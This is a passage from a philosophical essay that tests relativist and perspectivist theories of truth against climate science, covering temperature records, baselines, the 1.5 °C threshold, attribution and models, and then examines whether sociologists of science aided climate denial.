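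Massimi's realism in the book is about phenomena, which are stable events that scientists can infer from many kinds of data and from more than one perspective. One example is the bending of cathode rays in a magnetic field. This event is stable because the rays' response to the field depends in a lawlike way on their electric charge, and Massimi holds that this dependency would be the same if nobody had ever done physics. Inferring the event from data, however, does depend on people. According to CORDIS's *Placing realism in perspective*, a European Union summary of the project, no perspective can certify the truth of its own claims, and other perspectives have to assess them.

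A review of Massimi's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews praises its range but argues that its compromise fails, because the theory is realist only in the parts that are not perspectival. The reviewers argue that its lawlike dependencies hold whatever perspective anyone takes, while an anti-realist could accept the perspectival part. They are most troubled by Massimi's account of natural kinds, such as the electron, as groupings of phenomena that communities have identified over history rather than ready-made parts of nature. They worry that this blurs the difference between what there is and what we think there is. Potochnik is more sympathetic but asks whether the book adequately accounts for the ways communities shape scientific knowledge, and whether realists should be looking for single, unified natural kinds at all.

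The reviewers' first point is a problem for perspectival realism as a compromise. It matters less for the question of relative truth, because truth does not vary with perspective on either reading of the book.

### Which truths could still be perspectival?

Hasok Chang defends a stronger view. He argues that perspectivists can't limit perspective to knowledge, because we can think about nature only through concepts, and different systems of concepts are often incommensurable. In his view, scientists choose between these systems for practical reasons, and claims about what exists are true or false only within a system.

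Chang's argument depends on the systems not being comparable. Where physicists can derive one system's claims from another's, as with viscosity, they have compared them. Where they can't, the same problem arises as in Putnam's puzzle about whether there are three objects or seven. Either the two systems mean different things by "nucleus" and do not contradict each other, or Chang still has to explain how contradictory claims can both be true.

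Paul Teller's version is milder. He argues that models are always imprecise, so scientific claims are only approximately true, and whether an approximation is good enough depends on scientists' aims. Treating water as a continuous fluid works for an engineer designing pipes, but not for a chemist studying how single molecules evaporate. So the engineer can call "water is a continuous fluid" true enough while the chemist does not. But they can agree on how far water departs from a continuous fluid at each scale, and they lose nothing by saying this instead.

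Perspective matters slightly more in classification. The philosopher John Dupré points out that gardeners and botanists sort lilies differently. Gardeners call the day lily a lily, but botanists put it in a different family. Both groups are describing the same plants, and each can state the other's truths. Yet nothing in nature requires gardeners to sort plants by ancestry, so the question "Is it a lily?" may have no single correct answer until someone specifies a classification. Scientific truths do depend on a standpoint in this way, but that is because the question is incomplete, not because a proposition is true for some people and false for others. Perspectivists make a strong case that justification depends on a standpoint, because Ptolemy's followers had reasons for their astronomy that a modern astronomer lacks. But their arguments do not show that it was ever true, for Ptolemy or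 anyone else, that the sun circled the earth.

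## What in climate science depends on a choice of standpoint, and what does not?

Climate scientists work from a standpoint in every sense that perspectivists have in mind. They depend on imperfect instruments, research groups process the same readings differently, and their models simplify the planet. If the truth about an empirical matter ever depended on who was inquiring, climate science would be a good place to find an example. We can take its claims in order, starting with measurement, and ask what would change if somebody else had made them.

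### From thermometers to a global temperature

No instrument measures the temperature of the whole earth. Researchers estimate it from roughly a billion readings made since the late nineteenth century at weather stations on land and from ships and buoys at sea. Parker, in *Climate Science*, describes the usual procedure:

1. Researchers discard readings that are obviously wrong.
2. They correct the rest for changes that have nothing to do with climate, such as a thermometer moving to the other side of a station, a town growing up around it, or sailors collecting sea water in a different kind of bucket.
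3. They convert each reading into an anomaly, its difference from the average for that place over a reference period.
4. They average the anomalies within each box of a grid, so that regions with many thermometers don't count for more than their share.
5. They join the land and sea grids and average over the globe.

Anomalies remove some errors. If a station's average over the reference period is 24.3 °C, a reading of 24.6 °C is an anomaly of +0.3 °C. A thermometer that always reads a degree too high raises both the average and the reading by a degree and leaves the anomaly unchanged. As a result, scientists know more precisely how much the earth has warmed than how warm it is. The World Meteorological Organization, or WMO (2026), put the average temperature in 2025 at 15.08 °C, give or take about half a degree, but the warming since 1850–1900 at 1.44 °C, give or take 0.13.

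Research groups choose different stations, correct the records by different methods, and either leave an empty grid box blank or estimate its value from its neighbours. Two of the eight datasets that WMO combines are reanalyses, which researchers produce by running a weather model over past decades and repeatedly adjusting it to fit observations.

In all eight datasets, 2023, 2024 and 2025 are the three warmest years on record, and 2015 to 2025 are the eleven warmest. The year 2025 ranks second in two datasets and third in the other six. Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*, shows that much of the remaining disagreement is about nineteenth-century temperatures, when there were few thermometers. The groups reported warming for 2025 of 1.33 to 1.53 °C, each measured from its own estimate of the 1850–1900 temperature. With a common estimate, the range narrows to 1.39 to 1.47 °C.

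The datasets could still agree because they share a mistake. Climate contrarians have suggested that cities heat up the thermometers, that the corrections are biased towards warming, or that researchers manipulate the data. Parker assesses these suggestions using the philosopher Jonah Schupbach's idea that a further result supports a hypothesis when it rules out a rival explanation of the earlier results. People who shared some of the contrarians' doubts started the Berkeley Earth project as an independent check. They used many more thermometers and a different statistical method, and found about the same warming. They also found no statistically significant difference between the trends at well-placed and badly placed stations. The 20th Century Reanalysis project used no land thermometers. It inferred land temperatures mainly from air pressure and sea surface temperature, and again found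 similar warming. Parker concludes that even if the true uncertainties were twice the published ones, we could still be confident that the earth had warmed by at least 0.7 °C between 1880–1899 and 2020.

The figure for global temperature depends partly on convention. Land stations measure the air and ships measure the water, so "global temperature" usually refers to a mixture, and a scientist who defined it by air alone would get a slightly different figure. Whether a dataset is good enough also depends on its purpose. Parker points out that NASA's annual figures are precise enough to show that 2015 was hotter than 2000, but not to rank every year since 1880, because the margins of error of many years overlap. Someone who wants a complete ranking will therefore find the dataset inadequate, while someone comparing 2000 with 2015 will not, even if they agree about how warm each year was.

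### One year, two baselines

In 2025 the global average temperature was 14.97 °C in the dataset from Copernicus, the European Union's climate monitoring programme. Ara's *2025 was the third warmest year on the planet since records began* (2026) reports that the year was 0.59 °C warmer than the 1991–2020 average and 1.47 °C warmer than the 1850–1900 average. The two figures differ by 0.88 °C because the later period was that much warmer than the earlier one.

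An editor who printed only the smaller number, without its baseline, would make the warming look less than half as large. But "2025 was 0.59 °C warmer than the 1991–2020 average" is true for everybody, including people who prefer the other baseline, just as a Fahrenheit reading is true for people who think in Celsius. Scientists choose between baselines for practical reasons. The more recent one makes it easy to compare a year with the weather people remember. The 1850–1900 baseline stands in for the climate before industrialisation, although *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) notes that a little warming probably happened between 1750 and 1850.

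The older baseline also accounts for most of the uncertainty. WMO measures each dataset against 1981–2010 and then adds 0.69 °C, the estimated difference between that period and 1850–1900. The uncertainty is ±0.12 °C for this estimate and ±0.13 °C for the final 2025 figure. If WMO combined the errors in the usual way, by adding their squares, the spread of the eight datasets contributed only about 0.05 °C (0.12² + 0.05² = 0.13²).

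### Has the world passed 1.5 °C?

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. Whether the world has passed 1.5 °C depends on the period over which we average. *2025 was the third-warmest year on record, Copernicus data show*, from ECMWF, the European weather centre that runs the Copernicus climate service, gives several of the relevant figures. 张 and 朱 (2026), in *全球单月平均气温或首次较工业化前高出2摄氏度*, calculated from Copernicus data that November 2026 was probably the first month on record more than 2 °C above its pre-industrial average.

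| Period | Warming above 1850–1900 | Above 1.5 °C? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | About 2.05 °C | Yes | 张 and 朱 |
| The year 2024 | 1.60 °C | Yes | ECMWF |
| The year 2025 | 1.47 °C | No | ECMWF |
| 2023–2025 | More than 1.5 °C | Yes | ECMWF |
| 2016–2025 | 1.26 °C | No | Forster and colleagues |
| Long-term level in 2025 | About 1.4 °C | No | ECMWF |

November 2026 averaged 14.53 °C, which was cooler than 2025 as a whole. The planet is always cooler in November than in July, so scientists compare each November with earlier Novembers.

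Yearly temperatures vary around the warming trend, largely because of El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific that releases heat into the air, and its cool counterpart, La Niña. The Paris Agreement doesn't say how to decide when the world has reached a given level of warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has used averages over decades, including thirty-year averages centred on the year in question. For the current year, half of that period lies in the future, so scientists also need faster methods. Forster and colleagues estimate the warming that people have caused, which leaves out most of the year-to-year variation. This warming was 1.37 °C in 2025 and was rising by 0.27 °C a decade. At that rate it will take about five more years to reach 1.5 °C.

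"The world has passed 1.5 °C" is therefore incomplete in the same way as "the barn is nearby". An activist who asserts it about 2024 and an official who denies it about the long-term average can both be right, and they can find out that they agree by naming the period. Whether the threshold has been passed over a given period does not depend on who is speaking, so both should accept every row of the table. The warm years will soon make the short version harder to dispute, though. According to Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026), Copernicus also expects the average for 2023–2026 to be above 1.5 °C.

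Two groups that average over the same period can still have a real disagreement. The Copernicus average for 2023–2025 was above 1.5 °C, while WMO, using all eight datasets, got 1.48 °C. Both figures are well within WMO's margin of 0.13 °C. Naming the period does not remove this disagreement, because both groups are estimating the same quantity. Better data on the nineteenth century might show which estimate is more accurate.

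### How much of the warming have people caused?

Scientists can't run a controlled experiment with a second earth where no one burns coal. Many things influence the climate at once, including greenhouse gases, the sun, volcanoes, slow changes in the oceans, and aerosols, which are fine particles from burning fuel and other sources that mostly reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Around 1970 the atmospheric scientist Ed Lorenz proposed putting a suspected cause into a computer model, calculating its effect, and checking whether the effect was large enough to explain what had happened. Parker argues that models of this kind took climate science beyond qualitative speculation about causes.

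To attribute warming, scientists calculate how temperature should have responded to the natural influences and to the human ones, and compare the results with the observed record. Forster and colleagues combine three methods, which use observed temperatures together with either climate simulations or estimates of how much each influence has changed the planet's energy balance. Their figures for the average of 2016–2025 are:

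| Cause | Warming since 1850–1900 | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | +1.52 °C | +1.1 to +2.0 °C |
| Other human influences, mainly aerosols | −0.28 °C | −0.8 to +0.1 °C |
| All human influences | +1.24 °C | +1.0 to +1.5 °C |
| Sun and volcanoes | +0.04 °C | −0.1 to +0.2 °C |

Thermometers recorded 1.26 °C of warming over this period, and people caused practically all of it. The range of estimated warming from all human influences combined is narrower than the range for greenhouse gases alone because the observed temperatures limit the total. If greenhouse gases have warmed the planet more than scientists think, aerosols must also have cooled it more.

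The IPCC's wording has become stronger over time. In 2013 the IPCC judged it "extremely likely", meaning a probability of at least 95%, that people had caused more than half of the warming since 1950. In 2021 it called human-induced warming "unequivocal" and gave 0.8 to 1.3 °C as the "likely" range for its size since the late nineteenth century, meaning a probability of at least 66%. Scientists in 2021 were certain that people had warmed the climate but less certain by how much.

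What people call the cause of something depends on what they want explained. If they ask why 2024 was hotter than 2025, the answer is the Pacific. Hausfather estimates that El Niño added about 0.12 °C to 2024 and La Niña took about 0.05 °C from 2025, which accounts for the whole drop. If they ask why 2024 was hotter than the 1850s, the answer is greenhouse gases. A commentator who answers that second question by citing the Pacific is wrong, not speaking from another perspective.

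Dividing an effect among causes that interact also involves some convention. If two gases each change how much the other warms the planet, the contribution of one depends on whether we calculate it with the other present or absent. This affects how scientists divide the 1.52 °C among gases, but it has little effect on the comparison between human and natural causes, because the natural contribution is close to zero.

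### Why there are several climate models

A climate model is a set of equations for the movement of air, water and heat, which a computer solves approximately on a grid. Clouds are smaller than the grid boxes, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas, and different teams choose different formulas. Running several models shows how much the results depend on such choices.

The models give different amounts of warming for the same future emissions. Morrison's problem about models of the atomic nucleus seems to arise again, since the models can't all be right. But climate scientists don't regard each model as true from its own perspective. If one model gives 2 °C for a certain year and another gives 3 °C, at most one of them is right. The difference is only a rough indication of how much scientists don't know, because the models could all share an error.

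Parker describes a form of reasoning, based on jury theorems, that explains when agreement between models counts as evidence. Suppose three jurors each have a 70% chance of reaching the right verdict, and their errors are independent. The chance that a majority is right is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%, and it rises further with more such jurors. Climate modellers borrow ideas and code from each other, so their models resemble jurors who have talked before voting, and agreement among them is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

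The IPCC used to weight all models equally, a practice known as "model democracy". Some of the models it used in 2021 respond to carbon dioxide more strongly than other evidence supports and reproduce past temperatures poorly, so the IPCC weighted the models by their performance. Choosing how to weight them takes judgment, but some weightings are better than others because the models can be compared with the temperature record. According to Hausfather, the observed temperature in 2025 was almost exactly the average of 37 models. The observations for 2023–2025 were further above the centre of the IPCC's weighted projection, but generally within its range.

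Projections also depend on assumptions about future emissions. The 37 models were run on a path where carbon dioxide keeps rising modestly and aerosols fall quickly. If a government cuts its emissions faster, that does not show that the models were wrong, because they only project what would happen on the assumed path. People can choose how much to emit, but not what temperature a given amount produces.

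Forecasts for a single year are easier to check. In January 2026 Hausfather predicted that 2026 would be about 1.4 °C warmer than pre-industrial times and between the second and fourth warmest year on record. A very strong El Niño then developed. WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) put January to September at about 1.47 °C, and by November Copernicus was virtually certain that the whole year would exceed 1.5 °C. Hausfather's predicted ranking will probably turn out right, but his predicted temperature will probably be too low. His forecast was reasonable given what was known in January, but the year's actual temperature did not depend on what was known.

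### Where values come in

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgments as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We need more evidence that a drug isn't poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers now call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis, or rejecting a true one, inductive risk.

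Suppose two engineers accept the same range for future sea level, but one is designing defences for a nuclear power station and the other for a car park. The first may plan for a rise that has a 1% chance of happening, while the second ignores it. Neither is mistaken about the sea, because they differ only in how much protection they want. If each reported only the figure used in the design, they could appear to disagree about the facts.

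Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. The IPCC's defined terms, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, come close to this. For example, Forster and colleagues estimate how much carbon dioxide people can still emit, from the start of 2026, without warming the planet by more than 1.5 °C. For an even chance of staying below that limit, the figure is 130 billion tonnes, or about three years of emissions at the 2025 rate. It falls to 80 billion tonnes (about two years) for a two-thirds chance and 30 billion tonnes (less than nine months) for an 83% chance. Which chance to aim for is a question of values, but how much emissions must be limited to achieve it is not.

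Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's answer. To report that a probability is 66%, a scientist has to accept that it is 66% and not 50%, which requires judging when the evidence is good enough. In 2010 Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg added that values affect the models themselves. Modellers have limited time and computing power, so they have put some tasks, such as getting global temperature right, ahead of others, such as getting regional rainfall right. These priorities influence which results are reliable and how uncertain the others seem, and nobody can separate out that influence afterwards.

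This is a good objection because it shows that scientists can't hand all the value judgments to politicians. But it concerns what scientists can know and how confidently they should say it. If modellers had put rainfall first, we would know more about future rainfall, but it doesn't follow that more or less rain would fall.

Values matter more directly when people call warming *dangerous*. Part of the difficulty is again that the claim is incomplete until we specify who is in danger. A metre of sea-level rise may be dangerous for people on a low coral island and hardly noticeable to people in the mountains, and both groups can agree on this. But people who agree about who will be harmed, how badly and how probably may still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. No measurement could settle that disagreement, and the 1.5 °C limit reflects a political agreement about risk as well as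 scientific evidence.

### What each position must hold

Of the claims so far, "human emissions have warmed the climate" is the best test of the different views about truth. It doesn't specify an amount, so most choices about datasets and averages don't affect it, and it contains no words of praise or blame.

#### The global relativist

A global relativist must hold that this proposition is or could be false from some perspectives. As with Protagoras, "false for them" has to mean more than "disbelieved by them". If it means that they would reject the proposition after reasoning well by their own standards from all the evidence, then the proposition will be false for fewer people than the relativist may expect. The founders of Berkeley Earth doubted the temperature record, but reasoning by their own standards, they found the same warming that others had.

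The global relativist also has to explain why such different methods agree. The absolutist can simply say that the land really did warm, so both the thermometers and the reanalysis that did not use them showed it. The relativist can consistently say that the land warmed *from our perspective*, and that this is why, from our perspective, the methods agree. But the words "from our perspective" add nothing to the explanation, which is what Crispin Wright meant when he called relative truth an idle wheel.

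The Dutch philosopher Hans Radder used the ozone hole to argue against social constructivism, a view related to relativism that says scientific facts consist in what scientists say and agree on. If the hole existed only in what people said, it would vanish when they stopped talking about it, and governments would not have needed the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out the gases that destroy ozone. The ozone over Antarctica had also been thinning for years before British scientists reported it in 1985, which is hard to explain if the thinning consisted in what scientists said.

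Radder's argument works against anyone who thinks the ozone hole consists of talk. A more careful constructivist can say that scientists constructed the *concept* of an ozone hole, for instance by counting a region as part of the hole when its ozone falls below 220 Dobson units (a measure of the amount of ozone overhead). That threshold is a convention, like the 1850–1900 baseline, and might disappear if nobody talked about it, but the ozone would stay thin and let through the same ultraviolet light. The argument is less effective against a global relativist, who need not say that talk creates anything and can agree that, from our perspective, the hole would remain if everyone stopped talking about it.

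#### The epistemic relativist

An epistemic relativist can agree that the claim "human emissions have warmed the climate" is true for everyone, because epistemic relativism is only about justification. The view is interesting only if there is a coherent and fundamentally different system of standards by which the evidence does not justify believing the claim. Bellarmine's reliance on Scripture was at least a candidate. One is harder to find in the climate case, since people who reject climate research usually trust thermometers, statistics and physics elsewhere. Anyone who relies on a weather forecast is relying on the same kind of model that goes into a reanalysis.

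Parker shows that the evidence for warming also satisfies different philosophical theories of evidence. Bayesians ask whether the evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis. Julian Reiss asks whether the data fit the hypothesis and exclude the alternatives, and Deborah Mayo asks whether the hypothesis has passed tests that it would very probably have failed if it were false. The evidence is good by all three standards, so choosing between the serious standards makes no difference to this conclusion. This doesn't refute epistemic relativism, because someone could always describe a stranger standard. Starting points can also still matter. On MacFarlane's Bayesian suggestion, someone who began strongly convinced that people are too insignificant to alter the climate would need more evidence than others to give up that belief.

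#### The local relativist

Relativists about taste or morals can say it is simply true that the world has warmed. But two local relativisms from the philosophy of language do apply to some claims in climate science. If someone said in January 2026 that "2026 might stay below 1.5 °C", relativists about "might" would hold that this was true relative to what people knew then and is false relative to what we know now. And on MacFarlane's account of the sea battle, "the world will be 2 °C warmer in 2050" is not yet true or false if it is still open how much people will emit. Climate scientists mostly avoid this problem by saying what will happen *if* people emit a certain amount. Neither view applies to claims about warming that has already happened.

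#### The pluralist

Pluralists about truth have to say which kind of truth applies to the claim that the climate has warmed. The natural answer is correspondence, because thermometers, ice and sea water respond causally to heat, and the warming could have happened even if no one had been able to detect it, just as a cat can get wet and dry off without anyone seeing it.

"Human emissions have caused dangerous warming" is harder for the pluralist because, like "Cruelty causes lasting harm", it combines a causal claim with a value judgment, here about acceptable risk. Splitting the sentence into two claims helps: emissions caused a certain amount of warming, and this amount is dangerous.

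#### The perspectivist

Giere would have insisted on adding "according to well-confirmed theories" to the claim, whereas Massimi holds that only its justification depends on a perspective.

A revised estimate helps to choose between them. In 2018 the IPCC put human-caused warming in 2017 at 1.0 °C. With newer data and methods, Forster and colleagues put 2017 warming at 1.12 °C. Each estimate met the standards of its time, but it is more natural to say that the earlier one was slightly low than that each was true from its own perspective. The IPCC had allowed for such an error by giving a likely range of 0.8 to 1.2 °C. If truth depended on the perspective, human-caused warming in 2017 would be 1.0 °C for scientists in 2018 and 1.12 °C for scientists in 2026, and the new estimate would not correct the old one.

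Some people have no concept of a global average temperature, so they can't believe or deny claims about it. That is at most Bernard Williams's weak relativism. Herders who have never heard of the IPCC can still see that a glacier is retreating, and they can learn to calculate an average.

### Disputes over policy

Arguments about what to do depend on values as well as facts. Whether governments should limit warming to 1.5 °C, whatever it costs, depends on facts about climate and economics, but also on how much people today owe to people in the future, to poorer countries, and perhaps to other species.

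Economists express part of this in a discount rate, the percentage by which they count a cost as smaller for each year of delay. If emissions today will cause $1,000 of damage in a hundred years, then at a discount rate of 1% a year it is worth paying up to about $370 now to prevent the damage. At 5%, it is worth paying less than $8. People disagree about the right rate partly because they disagree about how rich future people will be, which is a factual question, and partly because they disagree about whether a person's welfare counts for less because that person will live later, which is an ethical one.

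Suppose A and B agree on all the facts, but A thinks we ought to spend $100 to prevent the damage and B thinks we ought not. The same three theories are available as in the dispute about pretzels. Contextualism again removes the disagreement, relativism makes the claim's truth depend on the values of whoever assesses it, and absolutism implies that either A or B is wrong about what we owe to future people.

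Local relativism is a serious option for the discount rate, though it wasn't for the temperature record, because people can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about the right rate, which no instrument could detect. It is not the only option, and it faces the same objections here as it does on other moral questions. If the value of future lives is relative to those who assess it, a generation that ruins the climate for its descendants may do right by its own standards, and the descendants' complaint is true only by theirs.

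Many policy disputes are about empirical questions, such as whether a carbon tax would reduce emissions, how many jobs it would eliminate, and whether nuclear power is cheaper than wind. People's answers may follow their politics, but the questions are still empirical, and a relativist about values has no more reason than anyone else to think that the correct answers differ for each side.

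## Has relativism helped climate change denial?

Several writers have accused academic relativists of making climate change denial easier. In *The Politics of Relativism*, Baghramian quotes the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who said in 2017 that postmodernists (thinkers who distrust claims to objective truth) had made it "respectable to be cynical about truth and facts". Other critics blame sociologists of science, some of whom call themselves relativists.

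The accusation that relativism has helped climate change denial could be a claim about logic, that relativist ideas give people a reason to dismiss climate science. It could also be a claim about history, that deniers have borrowed those ideas even though the ideas give no such reason.

### The strong programme

The University of Edinburgh founded its Science Studies Unit in the 1960s to teach scientists about science and society. Its first lecturers included David Bloor, who had studied mathematics, philosophy and psychology, and Barry Barnes, a former research chemist. In Briatte (2007), *Interview with David Bloor*, Bloor recalls that he and Barnes shared scientific habits of mind and wanted to find the causes of people's beliefs. Bloor called this approach the strong programme.

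Kusch, in *Relativism in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge Revisited*, quotes the field's two best-known rules. Sociologists should be impartial, explaining true beliefs as well as false ones, and symmetrical, using the same types of cause to explain both.

Suppose a woman believes her science teacher, who told her that people are warming the climate, and her brother believes a radio host, who told him that they are not. The truth of her belief does little to explain why she holds it, since she has never checked it. A sociologist who follows Bloor's rules will ask why she trusts the teacher and he trusts the host.

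The rules look less sensible when we apply them to the climatologists who measure the warming, because their thermometer readings surely help explain what they believe. Bloor agrees that evidence influences scientists, and he told Briatte that it is a "completely indefensible reading" of the strong programme to suppose otherwise. He thinks critics confuse his view with that of another sociologist, Harry Collins. According to *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, Collins wanted sociologists to treat the natural world "as though it did not affect our perception of it". A sociologist who did this with climate science would have to leave out the best explanation of why the scientists agree.

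Barnes and Bloor wrote in 1982 that they were not claiming that all beliefs are equally true. Bloor describes the symmetry rule as a demand for equal curiosity about true and false beliefs, and points out that the rule assumes some beliefs are true and others false. Up to this point the strong programme is only a method, and someone who believes in absolute truth could follow it.

Barnes and Bloor went further and endorsed epistemic relativism. They saw no sense in the idea that some standards are "really rational as distinct from merely locally accepted". In 1976 Bloor wrote that there need be no truth except "conjectural, relative truth". But he uses "absolute" in an unusual sense. In the interview he says absolute knowledge would have to be certain, eternal and in need of no qualification, and that scientific theories are always partial and open to revision. Most climate scientists would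 agree with that, and it is closer to fallibilism than to relativism about truth. Bloor also calls "true for you but not for me" an appalling thing to say.

A follower of the strong programme can therefore say that climate change deniers are wrong, though only by standards that have no neutral justification. This concedes less to deniers than it seems to, because they seldom have a rival system of standards.

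### Latour's second thoughts

The best-known confession of doubt came from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who had spent much of his career studying how scientists construct facts. *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (Latour, 2004) discusses a newspaper editorial about Frank Luntz, a strategist for the US Republican Party. Luntz admitted that "the scientific debate is closing against us", but advised Republicans to keep stressing the lack of scientific certainty, because voters who thought the science was settled would change their views about global warming.

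This alarmed Latour, who had also stressed the lack of certainty in science. He had meant to free the public from claims accepted as facts too early, but now "dangerous extremists" were using arguments about social construction to destroy evidence that could save lives. He compared these arguments to weapons "smuggled through a fuzzy border to the wrong party". He asked why it burned his tongue to say that global warming is a fact whether people like it or not.

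Latour remained a constructivist. He thought that critics like himself had been wrong to move away from facts, towards the conditions that make them possible, and should have moved closer to the facts.

Latour admitted that he had only "tiny cues" and "nagging doubts", and the Luntz memo is weak evidence for his worry. Luntz wanted to exploit uncertainty. He did not say that scientists construct facts, or that warming is true for some people and not for others. His tactic works best on people who expect science to be certain. Someone who already agreed with Bloor that all knowledge is provisional would have less reason to be impressed by it.

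### What sociologists wrote in the 1990s

In 2020 the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson published a long search of the academic literature, which showed that climate science had been a popular target among relativists in the 1990s. Hansson looked for three kinds of evidence:

- *Argument patterns*: relativists had supplied ways of reasoning that deniers could use.
- *Actual support*: relativists had themselves taken the deniers' side.
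- *Acknowledged influence*: deniers had used relativists' work or asked for their help.

Hansson found that the argument patterns were widespread, but they prove little. Constructivists complain that critics who cite such passages, as Radder did with the ozone hole, are attacking a view that nobody applies to real environmental problems. Hansson was surprised to find that several scholars had applied it to the climate.

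The American sociologist Frederick Buttel and his co-workers, including Peter Taylor, wrote three papers on the subject between 1990 and 1992. They claimed, relying partly on a report from the Marshall Institute, a right-wing think tank, that the consensus on the greenhouse effect had "raced ahead of the quality and quantity of scientific data". They argued that so many people believed in global warming because the theory gave environmentalists a single justification for all their goals and suited energy companies that competed with coal, and they did not include the strength of the evidence among the reasons.

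Hansson suspects that the rule of neutrality between beliefs led Buttel and his co-workers to leave it out. But they were not neutral, since they credited Reid Bryson, a scientist who rejected the evidence for warming, with "purely scientific grounds" and explained the majority's view by its interests. A neutral sociologist would have looked for both interests and evidence on each side. The claim by Buttel's group that the data were too weak is not relativist either, because it assumes a standard that the data failed to meet.

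Between 1994 and 1996 the British sociologist Brian Wynne criticised the climate models the IPCC used. He suggested that the modellers' culture might have determined their conclusions in advance, and he saw that deniers could use his work for a "political demolition" of the case for limiting greenhouse gases. But he wrote that his analysis did not show that the threat was unreal, and he did not want to side with the fossil fuel lobby. He thought governments could justify many of the same policies on other grounds.

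A third example is the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. With the anthropologist Mary Douglas, he had developed cultural theory, which explains people's fears about risk by the kind of society they prefer. In 1992 he called global warming an "environmental scare" in his introduction to a book that disputed it. In a later book, *But Is It True?*, he argued against it from temperature records for the United States, which covers 1.9% of the earth's surface. These records are poor evidence about the whole planet, but Wildavsky was using them to argue that the claim of global warming was false for everyone. He also wrote in that book that cultural theories like his own were "out of place in determining risk consequences".

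Other scholars were more careless than hostile. A 1995 handbook of science and technology studies, the field of most of these sociologists, discussed climate change in one short passage in its 820 pages. In it, Steven Yearley cited a 1991 article that linked temperatures to the solar cycle to suggest that scientists might one day deny what they now claim to know. He did not mention three 1992 papers that had found the sun's contribution to be much smaller than that of greenhouse gases.

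Pam Scott, Evelleen Richards and Brian Martin observed in 1990 that symmetrical analysis nearly always helps the side with less scientific credibility. Lynch notes in *Behind the Screens* that sociologists have worried ever since that the losers of scientific controversies will use such analysis to reopen them. Some sociologists welcomed the effect on principle, because they wanted to support the underdog. Malcolm Ashmore reasoned in 1996 that in a dispute between a tobacco company and a dying smoker, the company was the underdog, since it had lost the scientific argument. But a sociologist who always backs the scientific underdog is no longer impartial, and will often back people who lost because they were wrong.

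### Why the criticism faded

Buttel changed his tone in 1993, when he wrote that sociological analysis of environmental beliefs would not change the reality of global environmental problems. By 2010 Wynne was defending climate modelling and warning that the IPCC might be understating the danger. Few relativists have attacked climate science since the late 1990s.

Hansson doubts that new evidence changed their minds, since he dates the scientific consensus to 1988. He thinks it more likely that sociologists disliked being on the same side as the corporations that began to campaign openly against climate science in the early 1990s. Two sociologists who defend constructivism, Reiner Grundmann and Nico Stehr, partly confirmed this in 2010, when they wrote that scholars had avoided the topic of climate change because they did not want to help the sceptics.

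However, the evidence changed more than this account allows. In 1990 the IPCC thought that natural variability might explain most of the observed warming. In 1995 it concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence. A sociologist who called the case unproven in 1991 was therefore closer to the scientists' view than one who did so in 1998, and some may have stopped because the evidence had changed. The two explanations are compatible, and Hansson offers his own only as a plausible hypothesis.

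The sociologist Steve Fuller is the main exception. He has cited "Climategate", the 2009 release of stolen emails between climate researchers, as a glimpse of how scientists manufacture a consensus. In 2017 he criticized his colleagues for abandoning their own arguments whenever climate change deniers or creationists made good use of them. According to William Lynch's *Does Post-truth Expand or Restrict Political Choice?* (2022), Fuller has extended symmetry so far that it removes the difference between experts and the public, and he urges his field to embrace the result, which Lynch opposes.

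### Did any of it reach the deniers?

Hansson found much less evidence that deniers had learned from relativists. Wildavsky sat on the board of an organisation founded by Fred Singer, a prominent opponent of climate science. Sheila Jasanoff, a leading scholar in science and technology studies, reported that lawyers and companies had asked her to help undermine their opponents' scientific credibility in cases about dioxin, alcohol and asbestos. She refused. The clearest example of an activist who openly used the strong programme is Phillip Johnson, a founder of the intelligent design movement, who used it against evolution.

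In the documented cases of borrowing on climate, academics mostly borrowed from think tanks rather than the reverse. Hansson concedes that he could not establish how extensive the connections were.

In 2018 the literary scholar Aaron Hanlon had set a stricter test, writing that anyone who blames the academic left for right-wing relativism "must demonstrate a causal link". Hansson thinks this test is too strict, since historians of ideas seldom meet it. He gives the example of Arthur de Gobineau, a nineteenth-century racist writer. When later racists who knew Gobineau's work expressed similar ideas, historians took that as enough evidence of influence. But those racists had read Gobineau, and Hansson does not show that the people who ran campaigns against climate science had read Buttel or Wynne.

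The timing also counts against a strong version of the accusation. American tobacco companies began casting doubt on the link between smoking and cancer in the 1950s, about twenty years before Barnes and Bloor published their first books on the sociology of knowledge. The companies had the money and the motive to do this without a theory of truth. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway showed in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that a small group of scientists with industry and political connections disputed the evidence on tobacco smoke and later on global warming, using much the same methods.

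Sergio Sismondo, who edited the field's journal *Social Studies of Science*, went further in 2017. He called the field's debates about expertise "oddly irrelevant" to post-truth politics, in which facts matter less than feelings and loyalties. The sociologist Michael Lynch (2017), not the philosopher of the same name, notes that Fuller and some of his usual opponents, including Collins, agreed that Sismondo was wrong. Collins and two colleagues wrote that their field had "exactly the scepticism about experts" now found in politics. This resemblance does not show that one kind of scepticism caused the other, but it makes "irrelevant" too strong a word.

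Wynne defended his record in 2010, writing that constructivists had never simply denied what climate scientists claimed, and had wanted to understand the conditions under which the claims were valid. This fairly describes some of his earlier work. It leaves out a 1995 paper in which he and Simon Shackley added "if it exists" when they mentioned human-caused climate change, and a 1996 paper in which he said that his approach did entail "questioning the scientific knowledge involved".

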